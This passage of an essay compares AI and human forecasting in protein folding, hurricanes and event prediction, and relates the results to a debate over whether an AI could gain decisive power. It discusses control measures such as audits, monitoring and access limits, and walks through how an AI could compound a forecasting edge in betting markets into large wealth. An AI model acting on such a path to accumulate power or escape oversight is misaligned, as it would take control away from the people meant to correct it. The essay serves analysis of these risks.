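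The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. (Above 50, the overall fold is usually right.) With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold3 on proteins that had a closely related known structure, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold3 when a search found no such template. The agents also had no good way to check their work, because standard energy calculations were barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts.

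Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have underestimated coding agents. This is fair, since these agents were not built to fold proteins. But the results also suggest that skill at reasoning and programming does not replace what AlphaFold learned from its training. The test measures what the agents can do without the usual tools, though in everyday use an agent could run AlphaFold, as a biologist can.

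The distinction between general and specialised systems may not last. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general chat model to predict protein structures about as accurately as some dedicated models, such as SimpleFold. The model can also answer questions in ordinary language about what a protein does. It still needed special training, but one system could in principle be trained this way in many fields.

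Event forecasting is the only one of the three fields in which AI has no clear lead. It is also the most informative about general ability, because its leading systems are built around general language models. Alexander estimated in November that the models without the specialised software were only about six months behind.

### From better predictions to power

Much of the interest in these results comes from a dispute over whether a highly capable AI, or whoever controls it, could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power that nobody else could stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will keep improving, but argue that controlling it will be manageable if it is not much more capable than people who use AI. They would rely on measures such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

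AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this view. The group, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, argues that superintelligence is a meaningful concept and is possible, and that people can't rely on controlling an AI unless its goals are also aligned with theirs. Alexander treats forecasting as a test of this dispute. If AI forecasting levels off near the best people, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future, but if it goes far beyond them, we should worry that AI will do the same in other skills. Reeves doesn't think forecasting is a good test, but tentatively accepts persuasion as one.

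Hurricane forecasting is a small test of the claim that AI won't be much more capable than people who use it. In 2025 DeepMind's model mostly had smaller track errors than the specialists, even though they could consult it. But this was the specialists' first season with such models, and they may learn to use them better. So far the result counts against the claim for one narrow task, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the task is like chess.

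A small lead in accuracy can bring a large gain in power. Suppose a market prices events at 50% when their true chance is 54%, and an AI knows this. If it stakes 8% of its money on each of 1,000 such bets and wins 540, it ends up with about 25 times its starting money. Speed also helps, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. One company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

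Repeating that growth for another seven months would yield more than $100 billion, but the founder said this wouldn't happen. The AI had taken most of the easy money, and rival AIs had begun to compete for the rest. A better forecaster can therefore profit quickly and then run out of opportunities. Competition can also shorten a lead outside markets. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that competitors, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. That makes a lasting monopoly less likely, though a lead of months might be enough to secure one if AI improved very quickly. They also acknowledge that attackers can do harm without the slow organisational changes that most uses of AI require.

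Forecasts about other people's decisions have little effect unless somebody acts on them. Alexander's allies are campaigning for a US–China treaty to slow down AI. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the treaty was, and their answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander kept supporting the campaign, reasoning that such systems were probably unreliable on this kind of question.

An AI that wanted power would mostly need to predict the effects of its own actions, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen anyway. For example, a recession may help an opposition party win and then continue after the election, so a forecaster could use the party's victory to predict a weak economy without knowing whether its policies help or harm. Conditional questions come closer to what an actor needs to know, and AI was noticeably worse at them in FRI's earlier tests. CASP and the hurricane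 tables don't test this skill, because forecasts don't change the protein or the storm.

Even good predictions about one's own actions don't remove practical obstacles. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of new medical treatments, which often need 10–15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people. Better protein models may help researchers choose which drugs to test, but they don't make patients in a five-year trial respond any sooner. Narayanan acknowledges that a sudden break with past trends, for example from self-improving AI, could make this framework obsolete.

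The two camps disagree less about the AI that exists now. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement in which both sides agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does, and that high benchmark scores don't mean a system can do the corresponding job. CASP, hurricane verification and ForecastBench can show that experts had room to improve on a particular task, and sometimes how much. To learn whether an AI could turn a lead on these tasks into control over people or resources, researchers would have to test it on persuasion, long-term planning and acting against opponents who also have AI.
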